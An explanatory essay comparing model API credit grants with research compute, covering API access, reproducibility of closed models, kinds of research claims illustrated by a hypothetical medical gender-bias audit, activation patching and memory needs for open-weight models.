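# Model API Credit Grants as a Substitute for Research Compute

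## What a credit grant provides and what hardware provides

A model API credit grant is a prepaid balance that an AI company gives a researcher to spend on queries to its models. An API, or application programming interface, lets the researcher's program send text to a model on the company's computers and receive the output. The company sets the price of each use and deducts it from the balance, which can't be spent with anyone else. A researcher who moves to another university may not be able to transfer the balance, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

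Research compute means processors that the researcher controls. A university may own them, a project may rent them, or a public body may allocate them, as the US National AI Research Resource does. A server with eight graphics processors counts whether a laboratory owns it or rents it for a week. A researcher can use these processors to run an existing model, alter it or train a new one.

### Where the grants came from

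In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer its GPT-3 models through an API but did not release the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. It gave three reasons (OpenAI, 2020). Sales would help pay for research. The models were too large for almost anyone except big companies to run. And an API let OpenAI cut off a user who misused a model, which it could not do once other people held a copy. Alongside the API, OpenAI opened an academic access programme, which started with a very small number of researchers, including partners at the University of Washington and the Middlebury Institute, and soon had tens of thousands of applicants.

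Anthropic has given selected researchers access to its Claude models since 2022, before it sold them to anyone, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. It chose people who worked on safety or on the effects of AI on society. OpenAI's current scheme, the Researcher Access Program, has a similar focus. It subsidises up to $1,000 of credits per application for research on responsible deployment, risk and social impact. OpenAI also lists interpretability among its areas of interest, and asks how models work "mechanistically". Credits are poorly suited to mechanistic studies, which examine the numbers inside a model, because OpenAI's API does not return those numbers. Some related questions on the list, such as how to predict surprising behaviour, look easier to study from outputs alone.

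The question of whether credits can stand in for compute arises because universities can neither download the best models nor train comparable ones themselves. Ai2, a nonprofit institute, points out in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) that universities and small laboratories often rely on open models because they cannot reproduce them from scratch. Ai2 builds open models and has a stake in the argument, but its point about cost is hard to dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models closed and say that this helps prevent misuse. Researchers reply that limited access hampers independent evaluation and reproducibility. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports both positions.

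For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) surveyed the literature and interviewed AI researchers. They found that some researchers had dropped whole lines of work because they could not get adequate access to a suitable model.

### One request, there and back

In the shortest example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, the researcher's program names a model (claude-opus-5-5), caps the reply at 1,024 tokens and sends one message, "Hello, Claude". Models read and write text in units called tokens, and providers bill by the token. Short, common words are often a single token, while "computation" may be split into "com", "put" and "ation", in an example from Bucknall and Trager.

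The message goes over the internet to the provider, whose software converts the text to tokens and feeds them to the model. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and these steps repeat until the reply is complete. The provider then returns a record containing the text "Hello!", the name of the model, the reason the reply ended, and the token counts used to calculate the charge, in this case 12 in and 6 out. After a refusal, the record also gives the category of policy that triggered it.

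The service ordinarily keeps nothing between requests, so the program has to send the whole conversation each time, and the number of input tokens grows with it. Because the model works only from the history in the request, researchers can invent its earlier replies in experiments.

Some providers return token probabilities as well as text, so a researcher who asks a yes-or-no question can see whether "yes" had a probability of 51 per cent or 99. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, users can request probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, although support varies by model. Newer models may also drop the feature. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that those two models returned no probabilities while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.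 That is only one user's test, but a study that depends on probabilities should begin by running the same one.

Researchers may not see much of the output they pay for. Reasoning models generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. The sample bill in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* shows 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. OpenAI charges for all of them but shows the researcher only the other 162, plus a summary of the reasoning on request. If the reasoning uses up the output limit, the researcher can pay for a reply with no visible text.

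Claude Opus 5.5 is a closed model: its maker does not release the weights, and outsiders can use it only through a provider. The researcher cannot inspect its training data either, or its activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes an input. (The weights stay the same from one request to the next. The activations for "Hello, Claude" differ from those for "Goodbye, Claude".)

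Another difficulty is that an API may give access to more than a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists hidden instructions, output filters, web search and even additional models as things a provider can add. Small changes in a prompt can alter a model's behaviour considerably, so an instruction the researcher cannot see may cause a difference between two products that looks like a difference between their models. The paper's point about hidden instructions applies most clearly to chat products, because API users can write the main instructions themselves, although they cannot rule out additions by the provider.

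A free chat subscription is no substitute for credits in a study of the models themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI announced such subscriptions for 100,000 academics. Axios likened each to an account that costs $200 a month, so at list price a year's subscription is worth more than twice the largest grant under the Researcher Access Program. But OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promises access to ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the programming assistant Codex, and does not mention API credits. These tools may help a mathematician with a proof or a biologist with an analysis, but a researcher who wants to put the same 5,000 questions to a model under controlled settings needs the API.

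### A model on the researcher's own processors

An open-weight model, such as Ai2's Olmo, is one whose weights anyone can download and run. In an industry letter urging the United States to support such models, Microsoft (2026) adds that users can inspect and modify them. Michaelov and colleagues use the term only for models that also come with the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input.

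With those files and enough memory, the researcher can do the processing that the provider would otherwise do. No hidden instruction precedes the prompt, and no filter changes the reply unless the researcher installs one. The researcher can also read the probability of every possible next token, whereas OpenAI's API returns at most 20. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has offered the full set since GPT-3 and another early model, Jurassic-1. The model version stays fixed as long as somebody keeps the files, but different hardware or software can still change the outputs, so a careful researcher records both.

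Hardware also lets researchers read and change a model's activations. A researcher might record activations at one point in the network while the model processes a true sentence, paste them in while it processes a false one, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, that part of the network has some causal role in the answer, which is a stronger finding than any correlation between prompts and replies. Michaelov and colleagues have found no closed model whose provider exposes internal states.

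Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, such as several thousand court judgments, so that it handles legal text better. Researchers with their own processors can choose what the training rewards, hold parts of the model fixed, and compare the weights before and after. Credits can provide some of this too, because a provider can sell fine-tuning as a service. The API that OpenAI launched in 2020 already let customers train on their own examples. But the customer supplies the examples and gets back a model to query, while the provider runs the training and keeps the weights.

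Some research needs more than a server and open weights. Open weights come without the training data unless the developer releases that too, as the developers of the Olmo and Pythia model families have done. Ai2 describes a study in which Arb Research and several universities showed that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. The team needed Olmo 3's training data and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training.

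General cloud credits, which researchers spend with a company that rents out computers, count as research compute when they pay for processors. They can also pay for queries to closed models. Google, for example, sells access to its Gemini models through Vertex AI, part of its cloud business. A reviewer who sees "cloud credits" in a budget therefore has to ask whether the applicant intends to buy processor time or queries. Some studies of activations don't require researchers to have their own hardware. Michaelov and colleagues note that the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research facility, lets researchers examine the internal states of widely used open-weight models for free.

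### Running a model and training one

Budgeting mistakes arise most easily from confusing running a model with training one. Running a model leaves its weights unchanged. The processors need enough memory to hold the weights, and each token requires one pass through the network. Training adds a second stage to every pass. After the model predicts the next token of a text, the software compares the prediction with the actual token and calculates what small change to each weight would have reduced the error. The software uses these quantities, called gradients, to adjust all the weights slightly, then moves on to the next batch of text.

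By a common rule of thumb, running a model with *N* weights takes about 2*N* arithmetic operations per token, and training it takes about 6*N*. Training takes far more arithmetic than generating a reply mainly because it processes far more tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on roughly 300 billion tokens, which took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³, operations. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁴, so training the model took as much arithmetic as about 900 million such replies.

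VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* gives estimates of more than 350 gigabytes of memory to run GPT-3, a 2020 model, and more than $12 million to train it. A well-equipped department could have provided the memory, but very few could have paid for the training.

Fine-tuning uses the same procedure as training but on far less text, perhaps a few million tokens, so it needs only modest computation. Memory is the usual obstacle, since the software has to store gradients and other running totals as well as the weights. Some methods need much less memory because they adjust only a small set of added weights.

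Credits pay for running a model and sometimes for fine-tuning by the provider. A modest hardware allocation lets researchers run and fine-tune open-weight models and train small models from scratch. Neither is nearly enough to train a frontier model.

### Repeating a study

Other people can check a result only if they can use the same model, and providers change their models often. A snapshot is a dated version that a program can request by its exact name. OpenAI lists gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 as a snapshot, while gpt-5.5 is a general name that the company may later assign to a newer version. Providers also withdraw snapshots. Deprecation is the notice that a model will be withdrawn, and retirement, which OpenAI calls shutdown, is the date after which requests to it fail. OpenAI has deprecated gpt-5-2025-08-07 and will shut it down on 11 December 2026. That is sixteen months after the date in the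 model's name, and a paper can easily take that long to get from first experiment to publication.

The usual terms for checking results fit this situation poorly. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading society of computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results another team has confirmed, and its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines two of them. A team has reproduced a result if it obtains the same result using the original team's artifacts, such as code and data, and the same measuring system under the same operating conditions. It has replicated the result if it obtains it using artifacts it developed entirely independently. ACM swapped the two terms in 2020 to match other sciences, so they have the opposite meanings on badges awarded before mid-May of that year.

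A second team might send the first team's prompts to a closed model a year later. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, did much the same with published studies that had used OpenAI's models. They concluded that their work did not meet the definition of replication, because they used the original studies' materials, and did not quite meet that of reproduction, because those materials were often imperfect and the models could have changed in the meantime. They used the two words interchangeably.

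Even an unchanged snapshot may give different replies to the same request. OpenAI offered a seed setting meant to make its system repeat the same random choices, but it never guaranteed the result and has since deprecated the setting.

Loosely defined, reproduction repeats a study with its original materials, for instance by sending the same prompts to the same model snapshot. Replication tests the same claim with new materials, such as a fresh set of questions on the same subject. If either attempt fails on an open-weight model, the second team can load the original file to find out whether the model caused the failure. The team can't do this with a closed model that has since changed or been withdrawn.

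## Checking whether queries can answer the research question

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether AI models' medical advice changes with the patient's stated gender. The researcher writes 500 short patient descriptions, each in two versions that differ only in whether the patient is a man or a woman. The researcher then uses a program to send every version to three models through their APIs, with the question of whether the patient should see a doctor that day. The program sends each request 20 times, because a model can give different answers to the same request. The audit therefore takes 500 × 2 × 20 × 3 = 60,000 calls.

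Whether those calls are enough depends on what the researcher hopes to claim. The 60,000 replies can show that a model told a man to see a doctor at once and told a woman with the same symptoms to wait, but they may not settle the much bigger claim that the model has learned to take women's pain less seriously. To sort such claims, Michaelov and colleagues have the researcher first name the kind of claim, then check it against three problems that closed models raise: versioning, credit assignment and information restriction.

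### Six kinds of claim

An existence proof shows that at least one system behaved in a certain way at one time. A checkable solution is an output, such as a mathematical proof, that people can verify without trusting the model that wrote it. Evaluation measures what a model does with given inputs, on the assumption that it will behave similarly next time. Comparison does this for two or more models. The remaining two kinds of claim explain why a model behaves as it does, using either its outputs (a behavioural explanation) or what happens inside the network (a claim about mechanism).

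The verdicts below are those of Michaelov and colleagues. The examples come from the medical audit.

| Kind of claim | Example | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | A model gave a man and a woman with the same symptoms different advice | Yes | Yes |
| Checkable solution | A model wrote a working program to tabulate the replies | Yes | Yes |
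| Evaluation | The model sends men to a doctor more readily than women | Only in principle: versioning | Yes |
| Comparison | The gap is wider in one model than in another | Only in principle: versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Behavioural explanation | The gap arises because the model reads women's chest pain as anxiety | Only in principle: all three problems | Yes |
| Mechanism | Certain activations carry the patient's gender into the advice | No | Sometimes: may also need training data or code |

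The most important dividing line for a credit grant is between checkable solutions and evaluation. Claims above the line concern something the researcher already has, while claims below it concern how a system will behave again. Researchers can easily cross the line without noticing. The checklist that Michaelov and colleagues propose for authors and reviewers treats any statement that a model has a capacity or trait as a general claim, even if the paper never mentions future behaviour. For example, "this model is sexist" is a general claim, whereas "this model gave sexist advice in November" is an existence proof.

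### Three problems with closed models

The problem with versioning is that one run's results may not hold for the next, because the provider may have changed the model or, usually without saying so, the hardware and software that run it. Such a change can also spoil a study partway through. If the audit's program sent all the male versions on Monday and all the female versions on Thursday, the effect of an update on Wednesday could be mistaken for sexism. Sending the requests in random order guards against that, but researchers still won't know how the model will behave next year.

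Credit assignment means working out which part of a system produced a result. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with a setting that uses parallel computation while it answers. Comparing the two therefore measures the effect of the setting, but comparing GPT-5.5 Pro with another company's model measures the combined effect of model and setting, which the researcher cannot separate. The medical audit has the same problem. If a provider's filter added "see a doctor today" whenever a reply mentioned pregnancy, the audit would find a gender gap that had nothing to do with what the model had learned.

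Providers could solve much of this by offering the model on its own, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or by letting customers control every component around it. Until then, a researcher can study the whole product as sold, without trying to explain why it behaves as it does.

Information restriction means that the researcher sees only the model's text, which often isn't the right evidence. In medical diagnosis, for example, a doctor would want to know how confident the model is. The researcher can prompt the model to state its confidence, but the reply is only more text, and nothing guarantees that a stated confidence of 90 per cent matches the probability the model assigned to its answer.

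Michaelov and colleagues give a more everyday example, about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model's text is consistent with the physical world, a researcher would compare the probabilities it assigns to "leaves", which is unusual but would work, and "water", which wouldn't. An API that returns only the 20 most likely tokens allows this comparison only if both words are among them. The researcher could instead ask the model which ending makes more sense, but that tests how well it answers questions about sentences. Larger and more heavily fine-tuned models have an advantage at that task, so the change of method may make closed models look better than they are.

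Their definition of a closed model best fits ChatGPT in a browser, where text goes in and text comes out. Many APIs give somewhat more access. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, calls text-only access a black box and uses "gray box" for access that also provides more information, such as the probability of the output.

Researchers can obtain some exact statistical guarantees for a model they can only query. Suppose a clinic wants a model to withhold its riskiest answers while refusing no more than 5 per cent of questions. The clinic collects 199 typical questions, scores the model's reply to each for risk, and sets the cut-off at the 190th-lowest score. If a new question comes from the same source, the score of its reply is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. Only the top 10 places are above the cut-off, so the chance of refusal is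 5 per cent. In Dobriban's general rule, the cut-off for *n* questions and a permitted refusal rate of *α* is the (1 − *α*)(1 + 1/*n*) quantile of the scores.

The clinic doesn't need to know how the model works inside, but the guarantee holds only if the new reply comes from the same system as the first 199. If the provider changes the model, the clinic loses the guarantee and may not find out.

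### Is "only in principle" too strict?

Before this framework appeared, researchers including Rogers and colleagues in 2023 and Palmer and colleagues in 2024 questioned whether commercial systems such as ChatGPT had a place in research at all. Their use as baselines, the existing results against which researchers measure a new method, is especially contentious. A closed model makes a poor baseline if nobody knows whether its training data included the test questions, and it becomes useless for this purpose once nobody can run it. ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for conferences in computational linguistics, tells reviewers not to ask authors for closed models as baselines. Michaelov and colleagues know of no other research venue with a policy on this.

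They want researchers to use an open-weight model wherever possible and to justify any exception, though they don't call for a ban themselves. They think reviewers may reject a paper that doesn't meet these requirements.

Providers already sell dated snapshots, so a researcher can name the exact model. Michaelov and colleagues, who list three snapshots for GPT-4o, ask for a choice of exact version, continued access for long enough that others can make comparisons, and trustworthy assurances of both. A snapshot meets the first condition but does less for the second, since providers retire snapshots. The date in a snapshot's name also gives no assurance about the filters or hardware around the model.

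So the verdict seems right for a claim like "GPT-5.5 gives women worse advice", which has no end date. It seems too harsh for a claim about a named snapshot in a named week. Read literally, the checklist would label that claim an existence proof, the same label it would give a single odd reply. But a rate measured over thousands of randomly ordered calls is much better evidence than one reply, and another team can test it for as long as the snapshot is available. A reviewer could reasonably accept the measured rate but strike out any sentence that extends it to later versions.

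Some researchers study closed models because people use them, and Michaelov and colleagues largely accept this reason. If the question is how AI affects people or society, the systems in everyday use are usually the right ones to study, and a single harmful behaviour may matter at once even if nobody knows how common it is. But this reason gives weaker support to a study done through an API. Patients who ask a chatbot about chest pain mostly use an app, with the company's hidden instructions and perhaps a memory of earlier chats, some of which an API leaves out. A researcher who justifies the audit by the number of people who ask chatbots for medical advice should therefore run at least part of it in the app.

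Some tasks may be possible only with a closed model. Dobriban wrote in 2025 that the most powerful models were closed. Michaelov and colleagues argue that a closed model's reported score is not enough reason to choose it, because the score may reflect hidden components or test questions in the training data. This is a good objection to relying on leaderboard scores but a poor one when a closed model has produced a correct proof that no open-weight model has found, and they accept closed models for that purpose. They also allow a closed model's score to serve as an upper baseline, "however unstable", that shows what some system has achieved.

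The practical objection to open-weight models is that they take hardware and skill to run, whereas anyone with a grant can query a closed model. Michaelov and colleagues reply that making a study easier doesn't help if its conclusions are unreliable. They also point out that several companies host open-weight models cheaply. Some of these services, such as Hugging Face's, also return token probabilities. A researcher who can only send queries can therefore still use a model whose weights will remain available, but a grant of OpenAI or Anthropic credits won't pay for it.

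### What researchers have learned by querying

Experiments on people are a good use of queries because their responses are the main data. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with one of 19 models instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and typically lasted nine minutes. The team measured persuasion as the difference in average opinion, in percentage points, between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

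Queries alone supported several of the findings. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further than a 200-word message written by the same model. Telling models to supply facts and evidence moved opinion 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Because the team assigned the instructions at random, this comparison is valid regardless of what OpenAI or xAI had built into their systems.

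It was harder to tell whether larger models persuade better, because companies train their models for conversation in different and undisclosed ways. The team solved this credit assignment problem by training open-weight models of many sizes on the same 100,000 conversations, which required both the models' weights and the processors to train them. Among these models, a tenfold increase in the computation used for the original training was associated with a gain of 1.83 points. Among models that their developers had prepared for conversation, the estimate was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, which is compatible with a sizeable gain or a loss. For the closed models, even the amount of computation was an outside estimate.

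The team also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a version of GPT-4o to predict which of several candidate replies would be most persuasive. API credits could have paid for that part. When the team used the fine-tuned model to select replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

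Another part of the study was closer to a safety evaluation. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81 per cent of the models' 466,769 claims as accurate, and on a subset its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to changes in the later stages of training. They may well be right, but only OpenAI can know what else changed. The safe conclusion is that the name "GPT-4o" was not precise enough to identify the model they were testing.

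Labelling text is perhaps the most tempting use of credits in the social sciences. A model can sort 100,000 tweets by political stance far faster than a student assistant can. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied how using such labels affects researchers' conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. One task was to mark sentences in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, and a hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, the team ran the same statistical test with human labels and with the model's, and checked whether the conclusions agreed.

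The labels often led to the wrong conclusion, about 31 per cent of the time with the best models and 50 per cent with the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed an effect and those where they didn't. By the same formula, a researcher who ignored the data and guessed, saying "no effect" half the time, would be wrong 62.5 per cent of the time. Missed effects were more common than false ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5 per cent for detecting humour to over 65 per cent, in some set-ups, for classifying ideology.

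Careful wording of the prompt did little to help. It accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in risk that the team could explain, while the nature of the task accounted for 21 per cent. Error rates were highest for results near the usual threshold of statistical significance, where they approached 70 per cent. A dishonest researcher could easily abuse the method. By choosing among the models and a few paraphrased prompts, the team could produce a false positive for 94 per cent of the hypotheses that had no real effect.

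Most of the 18 models had open weights, so downloading a model doesn't solve this problem. The models are from the GPT-4o generation. Newer ones may do better, since the team found that more accurate models carried less risk, though still some. But the team had removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than those in a real project.

A small number of human labels gave the best protection. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers pooled human and model labels. Statistical corrections for the model's mistakes also reduced false positives, but they could raise the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A text-labelling budget made up entirely of API credits therefore lacks money for human labels, which may take a research assistant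 only a few days to produce.

### Proofs and programs outlast the model

A proof developed with a model's help is no less valid after the model is retired, because its correctness doesn't depend on where it came from. In *Geometry-Guided Proof Distillation for Sendov's Conjecture* (2026), a paper about where the critical points of a polynomial lie, the author used GPT-5-series models to suggest approaches, identities and code, but counts none of their output as evidence. The proof rests on written analysis and on a certificate, a file of numbers that a separate program checks. Readers can download the certificate and the checking programs and run the check without access to any OpenAI model. The download also includes digital fingerprints that reveal any change to the files.

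*The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared* (2026), a paper written with help from GPT-5.6, comes with a similar package, which readers can run with a single command. The package checks the finite parts of the argument in two separate ways. The authors caution that both checks start from the same input patterns, so an error in those patterns could go undetected by both, and that no computer has checked the argument as a whole.

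One paper can contain a result that lasts and another that won't. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) tested the model on a conjecture that a human had recently disproved. The conjecture held, roughly, that if you take all the sums and all the products of pairs from a large finite set of real numbers, at least one of the two collections must be nearly as large as possible. Huang built a simple program that had GPT-5.5 Pro plan, write and review a proof, with no instructions specific to the problem. Seven of eight independent trials produced correct disproofs, and in the eighth the model reported a gap in its own argument.

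The seven disproofs are checkable solutions, which mathematicians can verify at any time. The success rate of seven in eight is an evaluation of GPT-5.5 Pro as OpenAI ran it that summer. With only eight trials, a standard 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate runs from 47 per cent to nearly 100. Huang published the code and the intermediate outputs, so later readers will be able to see what happened, but they won't be able to repeat the trials once the model is no longer available.

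Someone able to follow the model's answers has to check them, and credits don't pay for that person's time. In *Optimality of a Threshold Policy for a Queueing System* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro found the key ideas of the proof in its first response. After many more rounds, its write-up was mostly right about the main ideas, but some of its arguments were still too brief to verify. A researcher's newsletter post, *Even more on AI and math*, describes a similar difficulty. The researcher struggled to follow a proof of more than seven pages that solved an open problem they had posed.

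The same post warns against concluding too quickly that a model *can't* do something. The researcher had tried the problem on GPT-5.5 Pro and got only partial progress. A colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, then got a full solution from it on the first attempt, after suggesting that it start by trying to prove the problem NP-hard, which roughly means that no fast general method is likely to exist. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) reports that neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.8 produced a complete proof when given only the statement of a problem the researchers had already solved. With a short list of hints, GPT-5.5 Pro sometimes recovered the main construction. A failure may therefore only mean that nobody has found the right prompt yet, while one success is enough to prove that a model can do the task.

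### What the medical audit can support

Even the existence proof takes some care, because a model's replies vary by chance. If a model recommends a same-day visit in 20 out of 20 replies about the man and none out of 20 about the woman, chance is not a plausible explanation. Most differences will be smaller. In a borderline case, where about half the replies recommend a visit, the difference between two sets of 20 has a standard error of 16 percentage points. If the researcher tests 500 pairs at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone could flag up to about 25 of them. The researcher should query the model again on the flagged pairs and report only those where the difference recurs.

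The audit is better suited to measuring the average gap. Suppose again that about half of all replies recommend a visit, and that the true gap varies between patients with a standard deviation of 10 points. Over 500 pairs, each model's average gap then has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, which is precise enough to support a statement such as "this snapshot, in the second week of November, recommended a same-day visit 5 points more often for men". The statement applies to descriptions like those the researcher wrote, sent through the API. A gap counts as bias only where the advice should be the same, so doctors also need to review the descriptions for cases where the patient's sex is a good medical reason for different advice.

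The program asks for a yes or a no, which helps. If the models wrote free-form advice and another model sorted it, the audit would have the same kinds of errors that Baumann and colleagues found in text labelling. Worse, the sorting model might be influenced by the patient's gender. Removing mentions of gender from each reply before sorting, and having people label a random sample, would reduce both risks.

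The researcher can compare the three models within similar limits. They can report that one company's service had a wider gap than another's during the audit, which is useful to a hospital choosing between them, but they can't conclude that one company trained its model more fairly, because a filter or hidden instruction might explain the difference. If one of the three models has open weights, the researcher can at least rule out such additions for that model.

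The audit is most likely to overreach when it tries to explain the gap. The researcher can vary the descriptions further, for instance by adding a normal heart tracing or removing any mention of stress, and see whether the gap shrinks. If removing stress makes the gap disappear, stress plays some part in it, but several internal processes could produce the same pattern. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, make a related point about simulations that use language models in place of people. They borrow the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can multiply numbers, but not in the way most people do. A simulation can likewise reproduce what people do without showing why they do it.

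The audit could thus find that a model behaves as if it mistakes women's chest pain for anxiety. To find out whether anything inside the model corresponds to that description, the researcher would have to record and change its activations, and more calls to a closed model won't make that possible.

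## Studies that need model weights or training runs

Researchers can't tell from a model's text output what inside the model causes a gap like the one the medical audit might find, because very different internal states can lead to the same reply.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, set out the geometry behind this. When a model is about to produce a token, it has condensed everything it has read so far into a list of numbers, *z*, often several thousand long. Each token in its vocabulary has a fixed list of the same length. The model scores a token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and the scores determine the probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, what counts is the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no", which equals the log-odds:

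log P(yes) − log P(no) = *z* · *v*

Here *v* is the list for "yes" minus the list for "no". Suppose each list has only two numbers and *v* = (1, 0). The internal states (3, 4) and (3, −10) then both give log-odds of 3, so the model answers "yes" with the same confidence in either state. In a real model, the log-odds measure the internal state along only one of thousands of directions, and the answer "yes" alone gives even less information.

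Token probabilities let an outsider measure the log-odds of "yes" against "no", as long as the API reports both. Chlenski and colleagues used this to test which parts of a prompt matter, removing one sentence at a time and recording how far the log-odds moved. This is a causal experiment on the input. It can show that the model's advice depends on a sentence about stress, but not how the model uses that sentence. They had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which return no probabilities. Asking a model to explain its answer doesn't solve the problem, because the explanation, like a stated confidence, is only more generated text.

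### Swapping activations between two runs

With an open-weight model, a researcher can intervene on its internal activations. The usual method, activation patching, needs two prompts that match token for token except at one word. In an invented example, one prompt reads "A man of 54 has had chest pain since this morning. Should this patient see a doctor today? Answer yes or no." The other has "woman" in place of "man."

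1. The researcher runs the man's prompt and saves the activations at every layer of the network and every token. The log-odds of "yes" are 2.0, which means a probability of 88 per cent.
2. The researcher runs the woman's prompt. The log-odds are 0.4, or 60 per cent.
3. The researcher runs the woman's prompt again but, at one layer and one token, overwrites the activations with those from the man's run. The later layers carry on from the altered numbers, and the log-odds come out at 1.6.

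The swap has closed (1.6 − 0.4) / (2.0 − 0.4) = 75 per cent of the gap, so something at that point in the network helps carry the patient's gender into the advice. Repeating the swap at every layer and token maps where this happens. The swap might matter only at the word "woman" in the early layers, and only at the last token, where the model forms its answer, in the late ones. The researcher also needs controls. Swapping in activations from a different prompt about a woman should change little, and a swap in the opposite direction should lower the man's log-odds.

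Even a clean result shows only where the information is and doesn't explain how the model uses it. To test the idea that the model mistakes women's chest pain for anxiety, the researcher could record activations on prompts that mention anxiety and on prompts that don't, and take the average difference as a rough "anxiety" direction. They could then subtract that direction from the activations for the woman's prompt. If this closes the gap, and subtracting a random direction of the same size doesn't, the idea has some support.

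None of this takes much computing. For a model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, a 40-token prompt allows 1,280 swaps, so 500 pairs of prompts need 640,000 runs. At two operations per weight per token, that makes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. One processor running at 150 trillion operations a second, roughly half the rated peak of Nvidia's A100, would finish in 46 minutes. Overheads might extend that to a day.

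Some internal measurements are not worth having. Researchers sometimes read attention scores, which record how much a model draws on each earlier token, as a sign of importance. Chlenski and colleagues found that these scores were very similar across open-weight models, but that one model's scores typically explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how much each sentence affected another model's answer. A researcher can measure that effect directly through an API by removing the sentence.

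### What credits can add to a mechanistic question

OpenAI's call for proposals covers how its models work "mechanistically" and whether researchers can identify the concepts a model uses, extract its latent knowledge or infer how its developers trained it. But OpenAI lets researchers spend the credits only on its publicly available models. Anthropic's AI for Science programme also excludes non-public models, as well as fine-tuning.

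A grant can still pay for the first stage of such a project, finding a behaviour worth explaining and establishing when it occurs. If adding a heart tracing to the prompt closes the chest-pain gap, any explanation of the mechanism must account for that. Credits can also pay for a model to help with experiments on open-weight models, with tasks such as writing matched prompts or grading thousands of replies. They can't pay for the swap on a GPT or Claude model, so a credit grant can't support a proposal to find the part of GPT-5.5 responsible for a behaviour.

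### How much memory a study needs

Developers usually store each weight in two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes (GB) of memory to load. Ordinary full training takes about 16 bytes per weight, or about 1,120 GB for the same model: two bytes for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages that steady the updates.

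| Weights in the model | Memory to load | Memory for full training | 80 GB processors to load | 80 GB processors to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 16 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 128 GB | 1 | 2 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 1,120 GB | 2 | 14 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 6,480 GB | 11 | 81 |

These are minimums. Fourteen 80 GB processors hold exactly 1,120 GB, which leaves no room for activations, so a laboratory would more likely use two servers with eight processors each. Training only 200 million added weights lowers the total to about 143 GB, of which the frozen model takes 140 GB. That could just fit on two processors if the activations are small.

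Real installations waste some memory too. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of a European service for studying activations remotely. The pilot assigned five 48 GB processors, 240 GB in all, to a model with 70.6 billion weights. The memory that the model didn't use sat idle because the system couldn't share a processor between models.

### Studies of how training shapes a model

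Queries can show what a finished model does, but not which part of its training caused that behavior. To find out whether online health forums taught a model to discount women's pain, a researcher could train two small models that differ only in whether their data includes such forums, then run the audit on both. The researcher could also trace an existing model's answers back to particular training texts. Michaelov and colleagues note that answering questions about the role of training data often requires some combination of the data, checkpoints and gradients.

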